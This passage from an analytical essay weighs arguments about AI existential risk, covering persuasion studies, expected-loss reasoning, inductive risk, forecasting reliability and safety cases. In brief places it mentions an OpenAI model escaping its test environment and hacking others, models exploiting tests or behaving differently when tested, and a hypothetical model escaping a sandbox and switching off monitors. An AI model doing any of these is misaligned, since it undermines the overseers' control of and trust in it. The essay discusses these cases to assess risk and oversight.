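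I think it's a weaker sign than that. FRI chose these sceptics because they strongly disagreed with the concerned group, and people who have already considered and rejected a view are harder to persuade than people who haven't heard of it. It's also normal for adversarial collaborations to end without a conversion. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in such projects in other fields reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24 percent reported no change and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer.

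The result fits two explanations. The sceptics may have given the arguments little weight because they noticed real gaps in them. Or their initial estimates may have been so low that even good arguments would have left them below 1 percent. Moving from 0.12 to 20 percent would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208, and hardly any argument about the future deserves that much trust. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to show the sceptics an argument with no gaps, and nobody has one. So the collaboration is good evidence that priors and world views matter as well as gaps, but it doesn't show whose priors are better.

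### Which premises people dispute

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of these disagreements in transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast features long interviews, and many of its guests come from AI research. Two language models separately extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them. A third model checked both attempts against the transcripts and produced a final version.

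About three quarters of the 1,943 conclusions relied on at least one premise that the guest hadn't stated. The models filled in the missing premises on the assumption that the guest's reasoning was meant to be coherent. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that keeping a superintelligence safe forever would be like keeping a hugely complex program free of bugs for a century or more. The models added the premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.

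This method uses software to apply the principle of charity. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them. This suggests that the models interpreted the guests well, though reviewers can't know what a guest was privately thinking.

Koçak and colleagues then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. In 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other. For these pairs, they used the models to identify which premises clashed and which of those clashes were roots, meaning that settling another clash wouldn't resolve them. The table compares how often each type of premise appeared in the arguments with how often it was the root of a disagreement.

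| Type of premise | Share of premises (percent) | Share of root disagreements (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: what leads to what | 28.6 | 40.1 |
| Forecast: what will happen | 10.7 | 25.7 |
| Factual: what is true now | 38.6 | 19.0 |
| Evaluative: what is good or bad | 16.6 | 11.1 |

Definitions account for the small remainder. One pair is Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks people exaggerate the danger. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a disaster caused by a bad one. The FRI participants identified much the same disagreements over eight weeks.

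The podcast guests are not a random sample of any population. The 9,182 pairs also come from fewer than 200 conclusions, so each argument counts many times. Koçak and colleagues accounted for this repetition when they calculated their margins of error, and the main pattern remained. They didn't judge whether the premises were true.

Grace suspects that "goal-directed" changes meaning partway through the basic case, and the small share for definitions also doesn't rule that out. A comparison between two speakers can easily miss a word whose meaning shifts within one speaker's argument.

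They also found that, across all the topics in the interviews, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. A reader who distrusts long arguments, as the superforecasters did, should therefore discount the optimists' arguments nearly as much as the pessimists'.

### Ten arguments and one about music

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out each argument in a few sentences. "Competent non-aligned agents" is close to the basic case. "Second species" is the familiar argument from humans' dominance over other animals. The "catastrophic tools" argument is that AI will speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and put them in more people's hands. The "human non-alignment" argument is that AI may give some people the power to create a future that most others would find catastrophic.

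In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Nathan Young and a colleague at AI Impacts tested these arguments on about 570 members of the American public in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again. Some people read a control argument, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

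In the largest round, 20 percent of people raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them and 65 percent didn't change them. The average rose by about 1.3 percent. The arguments that raised estimates most were human non-alignment, catastrophic tools, and one about events moving too fast for people to control. Second species and competent non-aligned agents ranked lower, and the argument from expert opinion ranked last.

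The music argument was rated the third most compelling of the eleven, although it gives no reason to expect a disaster. Somewhat more encouragingly, it did badly at raising people's estimates of the risk. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero. Young and his colleague found such answers hard to make sense of, and called the poll small and scrappy. With 500 people and eleven arguments, only about 45 people read each argument, and about nine of them would have raised their estimates, so a repeat of the poll could easily produce a different ranking.

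How much an argument raises readers' estimates is also a poor measure of how good it is. The expert-opinion argument cites median estimates from various groups of experts, which are often between 0.4 and 5 percent. The average participant started at 24 percent, and a commenter pointed out that such a person should lower their estimate on learning this. That would be a correct response to the evidence, but it would appear in the poll as a failure of the argument.

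In the first round, Young and his colleague listed counterarguments below each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. When they removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. They didn't assign people at random to the two versions, but the result is plausible and suggests that an article's effect on readers depends partly on whether its author mentions the gaps.

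A reader of the list on AI Impacts' blog objected that it doesn't distinguish the claim that an existential catastrophe is possible from the claim that it is likely. The reader had taken AI Impacts' poll questions to be about what is likely, and so had often answered no. Most disputes they had come across were about whether the risk was below 20 percent or above 50, which makes a great difference to what people should do.

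The objection is right, and the problem is in the arguments as well as the poll. The conclusion of "Second species" is that AI will dominate humans, while that of "large impacts" is only that big changes tend to raise the chance of big risks. Someone who finds both convincing has accepted an extreme conclusion and a very modest one, and a rating out of 5 doesn't record the difference. The arguments also overlap, as AI Impacts warns, so ten convincing ones are not ten separate pieces of evidence. A LessWrong commenter on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* was worried about AI but thought none of the ten explained the reasons very well.

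### Headlines, articles and a talk

Nobody seems to have published a randomised test in 2025 or 2026 comparing moderate and extreme messages about AI risk, or brief and detailed arguments. It wouldn't be hard for researchers to give two groups the same premises, followed by a conclusion that the risk is 10 percent for one group and 90 percent for the other, or to give one group a paragraph and the other twenty pages. Until someone runs such a test, claims that careful arguments persuade more or fewer people than alarming ones are guesses.

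The closest large test is in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The existential threat headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the effect was too uncertain to rely on.

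People who read these headlines were not consistently less concerned about present harms, and everyone rated present harms as more likely than existential ones. This is evidence against the Distraction Argument as a claim about the public, though legislators and newspapers might behave differently.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used longer texts. Their main result, from 815 people, was that describing AI in human terms makes little immediate difference to what readers think of it. But 97 of these people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms, and afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society. The Bayes factor for this change was about 147,000, which means the data were that many times more likely if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. It doesn't measure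 how much they changed.

The readers also had less confidence in safety testing, but the questions about it were worded differently before and after the articles, which may explain some of the change. The result was inconclusive on whether the articles changed readers' views about humans losing control of AI. So alarming articles clearly made people more negative about AI, but it is unclear whether they made anyone more likely to believe the extreme conclusion.

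In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A 35-minute conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and some audience questions followed. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report survey answers from 89 people who estimated, both before and after the event, the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, about as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 would raise it.

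Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. They may have learned the most because they started out knowing the least, or they may have been the least able to spot what was missing from the argument, like the readers who find false arguments as convincing as true ones. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right. It also had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and the speaker was one of the two people who wrote up the results.

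Campaigners have also tested messages, mostly to learn what will make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them in every demographic group. Jobs and children had the most potential. In the summer of 2026 the firm Engagious played messages to focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who registered their reactions on a dial. The test did not include a randomised comparison. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and leaving catastrophe until last.

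People can believe a message without acting on it, so these results don't contradict the experiments in which frightening headlines raised people's estimates. People can also reject a message without finding fault in its reasoning. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* collected reasons from Americans who disagreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Among them, 23.4 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 8.8 percent said AI would be under our control. Many others argued that different threats were more imminent, which is an objection to the priority rather than to the probability of extinction.

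Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people dismiss talk of extinction partly because they avoid reminders of death, and partly because nothing in their own lives resembles the danger. The researchers base this on psychological research about other subjects, such as conversations between cancer patients and their families. If the findings also apply to AI, some people would dismiss a complete argument as quickly as one full of gaps.

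## When an incomplete argument is enough to act on

People who think AI probably won't kill everyone can still have good reason to guard against it. Most homeowners don't expect a fire, but they buy smoke alarms because alarms are cheap and fires are terrible. They would need a much better argument to justify a precaution as expensive as moving out of every building that contains wood.

### Weighing a precaution against its cost

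The simplest rule is that a measure is worth taking if

risk removed × loss > cost.

The risk that the measure removes is the probability of the disaster without it minus the probability with it. The measure's downsides include whatever people give up and any new dangers it creates.

Suppose we value each of the world's roughly 8 billion lives at $1 million and ignore future generations. Extinction would then cost $8,000 trillion. Governments could spend $20 billion on safety research and on monitoring AI systems for dangerous behaviour, which would remove one thousandth of the risk. Or they could agree on a long worldwide ban on advanced AI, which would remove 40 percent of the risk but cost $200 trillion in lost growth and medical progress. The table shows what each measure would be worth, depending on how likely we think extinction is.

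| Credence in extinction | Research and monitoring (cost: $20 billion) | Worldwide ban (cost: $200 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | $8 billion | $3.2 trillion |
| 1 percent | $80 billion | $32 trillion |
| 5 percent | $400 billion | $160 trillion |
| 10 percent | $800 billion | $320 trillion |

Research and monitoring are worth their cost above a credence of 0.25 percent, and the ban above 6.25 percent. A reader whose credence is 5 percent should therefore support research and monitoring but oppose the ban, while a reader at 10 percent should support both. So supporting even a ban doesn't require accepting the extreme conclusion, provided the ban works as well as assumed here and costs no more.

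But the ban might not work this well. If some countries ignored it and it removed only 10 percent of the risk, a reader would need a credence of 25 percent to support it. If it drove the research into secret military laboratories that took less care, it could increase the risk, and then no credence would justify it. To predict the ban's effect, we need to know who would build dangerous AI and what would make it dangerous. The case for doom has gaps on these questions, which weaken the case for a ban both by lowering the credence and by making the ban's effect harder to predict.

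Research can also help to fill gaps in the argument, and this may be worth far more than the risk the research removes directly. Suppose a reader at 5 percent thinks a research programme has a 10 percent chance of raising their credence to 32 percent and a 90 percent chance of lowering it to 2 percent. At 32 percent, the ban would be worth $824 trillion more than it costs. A 10 percent chance of finding this out is worth about $82 trillion, and the programme costs $20 billion. Even if the programme had only a 1 percent chance of producing useful results, it would be worth about $800 billion. However, the results are only this valuable if a ban is still possible when they arrive, so someone who expects superintelligence within a few years has less reason to wait for them.

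### How much evidence is enough

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, it makes sense to demand much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

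Philosophers call the chance of acting on a false alarm or missing a real danger inductive risk. If a false alarm would do harm *F* and missing a real danger would do harm *M*, a warning is worth acting on when the probability that it is true is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). That threshold is 50 percent if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 1 percent if missing the danger is 99 times as bad.

This doesn't make the danger more likely. A museum is no more likely to catch fire when it is full of paintings than when it is empty. Someone who raised their credence in extinction because extinction would be terrible would count the loss twice, since the rule already multiplies the probability by the loss.

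Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied to Rudner that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 5 percent has already accepted the claim that the evidence supports that figure.

Heather Douglas strengthened Rudner's case by looking at the choices scientists make before they have any probability to report. In research on whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver counted different numbers of tumours. Somebody has to classify the borderline slides, and people who worry more about poisoning the public than about needless regulation may classify more of them as showing tumours. AI testers face a similar choice when it's unclear whether a transcript shows a model trying to deceive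 someone. Douglas allows values to influence how much evidence to demand, but not to serve as evidence.

On most views, the stakes affect whether to accept a claim as a basis for action, but not how probable it is. (Some philosophers hold that high stakes can also stop a person from knowing something, or from being justified in believing it outright.) TAG's last step, that readers should disbelieve in doom, therefore doesn't settle what governments should do. Critics can also appeal to inductive risk. A mistaken worldwide ban would do enormous harm, so they can reasonably demand strong evidence before supporting one.

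### Flint's case from few premises

An argument that aims only to justify some precautions may be able to leave out the premises that people dispute most. In *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, Alex Flint (2021) tried to make a four-step case for concern without assuming that AI will be goal-directed, improve quickly or ever take power from people.

1. **Attention.** Every powerful system today depends on people to make it work. A court can't function without judges and clerks, and Google's search engine would stop without the people who maintain it. A Mars rover can do a few things alone, but it influences the future only through people who use its data. AI may soon make it possible to build systems that are powerful and don't need people in this way, which is a big enough change to deserve attention.
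2. **Concern.** People are good at improving things they can tinker with, and they can't tinker with human minds. They will be able to tinker with every part of the new systems, so human power will probably grow quickly, even if people later lose it. Over the last ten thousand years, existential risk has grown along with human power.
3. **Intervention.** Companies were introducing machine learning about as fast as they would if only economic incentives mattered. If humanity had chosen the safest pace, it would be a strange coincidence for that to be the same pace.
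4. **Action.** It takes a very strong argument to show that nothing would help, because even one slightly effective action would refute it.

The second step is the most important. Flint leaves AI risk out of the historical comparison because including it would make the argument circular. He compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly gets vast wealth and the ability to remake the world. This would probably go badly, though it might not if the power came slowly and the teenager grew wiser along the way.

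Flint's argument avoids Grace's worry that "goal-directed" changes its meaning, because it never uses the idea. It also covers worlds in which AI does exactly what its owners want. But the historical trend is weak evidence, since most of the rise in existential risk came from a few inventions, such as nuclear weapons. Greater power also protects people from some dangers, such as asteroids and famine. The trend doesn't show how much AI will add to the risk, so a reader can accept the argument and still not know whether their credence should be 0.1 percent or 10 percent.

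The third step has become weaker since 2021. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it was pacing the development of its models, and had paused some internal training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. So at least one company was moving more slowly than it could have. Flint had allowed for this by saying that a slower pace wouldn't by itself show that humanity was handling AI well.

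Flint's fourth step shows that some useful action probably exists, but not what it is or whether it is worth doing. It supports a search for good measures, which takes few resources. Flint then goes further and says that a person can always make a problem the top priority in their life and be willing to give up everything else for it. That would be a very large sacrifice for an individual, and an argument with so few premises doesn't justify it.

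### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

The expected-loss rule needs probability estimates, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has any that governments should rely on. They don't object to researchers forecasting extinction. But they think a government that limits what people may do owes those people an explanation, and that it can't give one by citing an estimate with no sound method behind it.

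They consider three ways to justify a probability. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can use thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones happen, because physics connects the two, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third way is personal judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less.

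Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that a forecaster's track record can show whose judgment to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but says 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95 percent chance of scoring better on a standard scoring rule. But this assumes that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1 percent, and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough. If every question was about such an unlikely event, about a thousand would be enough. So detecting this kind of exaggeration isn't impossible, contrary to what they claim, though nobody has a thousand settled questions that resemble human extinction.

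They suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They conclude that governments should choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. They also conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, because such restrictions would probably increase the risk.

A reader commented that if the forecasts are this unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful. The reader added that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

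Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that words such as "negligible" are also estimates, only vaguer ones. In her example, someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million sees a 1 percent chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a risk of at least ten in a million. The mistake supports Hickman's point, since nobody could have found it if the person had only called the risk negligible.

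Her other main example is less convincing. In December 2021 Metaculus users gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023, and by 11 February they had raised it to 70 percent. Russia invaded on 24 February. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can predict geopolitical events well, and doubt that this skill carries over to predicting extinction.

A better reply is that a probability can be useful without being accurate, as long as it is clearly above or below the threshold for a decision. In the example with two measures, research and monitoring are worthwhile if the probability is above 0.25 percent. About three quarters of the experts in the tournament gave a higher figure than that, and so did the median superforecaster, at 0.38 percent. The threshold for the ban, 6.25 percent, is in the middle of the experts' range. Their disagreement therefore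 only slightly weakens the case for research and monitoring, but it leaves the case for the ban unsettled.

This is close to the policy Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but they ask for measures that help even if the risk is negligible. That is too strict, because it would rule out smoke alarms, which are useless in a house that will never catch fire.

Another reader raised a problem that better forecasts wouldn't solve. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect them. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as a normal part of building a product. An overall probability of doom therefore doesn't show how much risk a policy would remove. This is a serious problem for anyone who goes straight from "the risk is 10 percent" to "we should ban it". Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by estimating the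 probability of disaster with and without a particular policy.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Multiplying a probability by a loss can also lead to absurd results. Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice.

Suppose we count future generations, and extinction would prevent 10 million billion lives. If each life is valued at $1 million, the $200 trillion ban would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 50 million. No evidence about AI could confirm or rule out such a small effect. Someone else could claim that the ban would raise the chance by 1 in 50 million, perhaps because it delayed a technology that could stop an asteroid, and under the same rule we should then oppose it. People could use the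 rule to justify any policy by inventing possibilities this small.

This worry doesn't apply to a credence of 5 percent, 1 percent, or probably even 0.1 percent. People regularly insure their homes against fires that are less than 1 percent likely in any year. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that a 1 percent risk to billions of people would justify drastic policies, but this is a problem only if the estimate has no good basis. If it were well supported, drastic policies might be sensible.

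A precaution can be reasonable even when the harm it guards against is unlikely. Aircraft designers aim for a chance of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour, as Navaie (2026) notes in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. They have data on how parts fail, so they can tell whether a change makes a plane safer. The worry about acting on low probabilities applies when a probability is both tiny and so poorly supported that nobody could distinguish it from zero.

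Thorstad's estimate in his review of Carlsmith, 0.00002 percent, is in this region. At that credence, the $20 billion programme of research and monitoring would be worth $1.6 million. To justify it, we would have to value the loss 12,500 times more highly, for example by counting future generations. Someone with Thorstad's credence can reasonably refuse to do this. Someone with a credence of 1 percent doesn't need to value the loss more highly, because the lives of people alive today are enough to justify the programme.

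How much an action would reduce the risk also matters. A donor who is told that a gift will lower a 5 percent risk by one part in a trillion should be as suspicious of that figure as of a one in a trillion chance of doom.

### Asking developers to show that AI is safe

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of evidence on people who want restrictions, because a state shouldn't limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But a company that builds superintelligence relies on the belief that the system will be safe, which reasonable people also reject, and it exposes everyone to its mistakes. If people should justify their actions to those they affect, developers should justify building such a system.

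In aviation and nuclear power, companies provide this explanation in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly refers to a system that is "acceptably safe". Neither definition requires proof that nothing can go wrong.

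For example, a developer might claim that its employees can use a new model to write software for six months without the model causing a catastrophe. It could support this with three claims: that the model can't escape from its sandbox (an isolated computing environment), that monitors would notice if it did, and that staff would then shut it down in time. Each claim needs evidence, such as tests in which experts tried to break out of the sandbox. A reviewer can then look for the same kinds of gap that Grace found in the case for doom, and ask whether the protections would fail together, since a model that could escape from the sandbox might also be able to switch off the monitors.

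The developer now has to define its terms, state its premises and answer objections. Critics only have to show that the developer relies on a claim it hasn't supported, not that the system would kill anyone.

Navaie proposes rules for how researchers should document such claims. The evidence should be stronger when a failure would be more severe and harder to reverse, which applies Rudner's point about drugs and belt buckles to claims of safety. He also recommends a register of uncertainties, with figures for the remaining risk, so that gaps are on record and other people can challenge them. In his pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations or the remaining risk, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its central claim. The sample is very small and one person coded all of it, but it suggests that researchers admit gaps much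 more often than they let others look for them.

### What OpenAI proposed

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for the reinforcement learning stage of training. They cover alignment, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Under the guidelines, developers should penalise models for exploiting their tests and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. They should also attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, keep records that nobody can alter, and have a system that automatically pauses training when it detects serious misbehaviour.

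OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity. The guidelines covered only this stage of training, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

OpenAI had already acted on a similar idea in August, when it held back its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence of alignment, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported. By November it had introduced safety cases, and a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before public release. OpenAI says its advisory group may review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board. That is better than no review, but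 people connected to the company are still judging its argument. Rejecting a safety case could cost OpenAI a great deal of money, so outside reviewers would be more likely to question the gaps in it.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. One reason for a common standard is that a company that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals.

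### Whether safety is as hard to prove as doom

If nobody can write a complete argument for doom, perhaps nobody can write one for safety either. Requiring proof of safety would then amount to a ban, and the requirement's supporters would have obtained that ban without completing their own argument.

Navaie agrees that no finite set of tests can fully establish the safety of a general-purpose system, because people can use it in effectively unlimited ways. Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If a model passes all of 300 independent tests, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 percent. For the same confidence in a rate below one in a million, it would have to pass about 3 million tests without a failure. Both figures assume that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way when it detects that it is being tested.

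But a safety case has a much narrower conclusion than the case for doom. The developer has to show only that one system is safe enough for one use, and can restrict that use to make this easier. A model with no internet access that is too weak to plan a long attack may need only a short argument. Anthropic, which has published sketches of safety cases, thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. It asks for a clear argument that others can check, ideally with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

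The objection is much stronger when applied to superintelligence. Developers couldn't rely on the system being weak, they might not understand what it was doing, and a failed test could leave them no chance to run another. Safety might then be as hard to prove as doom, and somebody would have to decide, without either proof, whether to build the system.

The expected-loss rule can still help with that decision. If extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion and a year's delay would cost $4 trillion, the delay must lower the risk by at least 0.05 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent would need a year of safety research to remove one hundredth of it, while someone who puts it at 0.1 percent would need the year to remove half.
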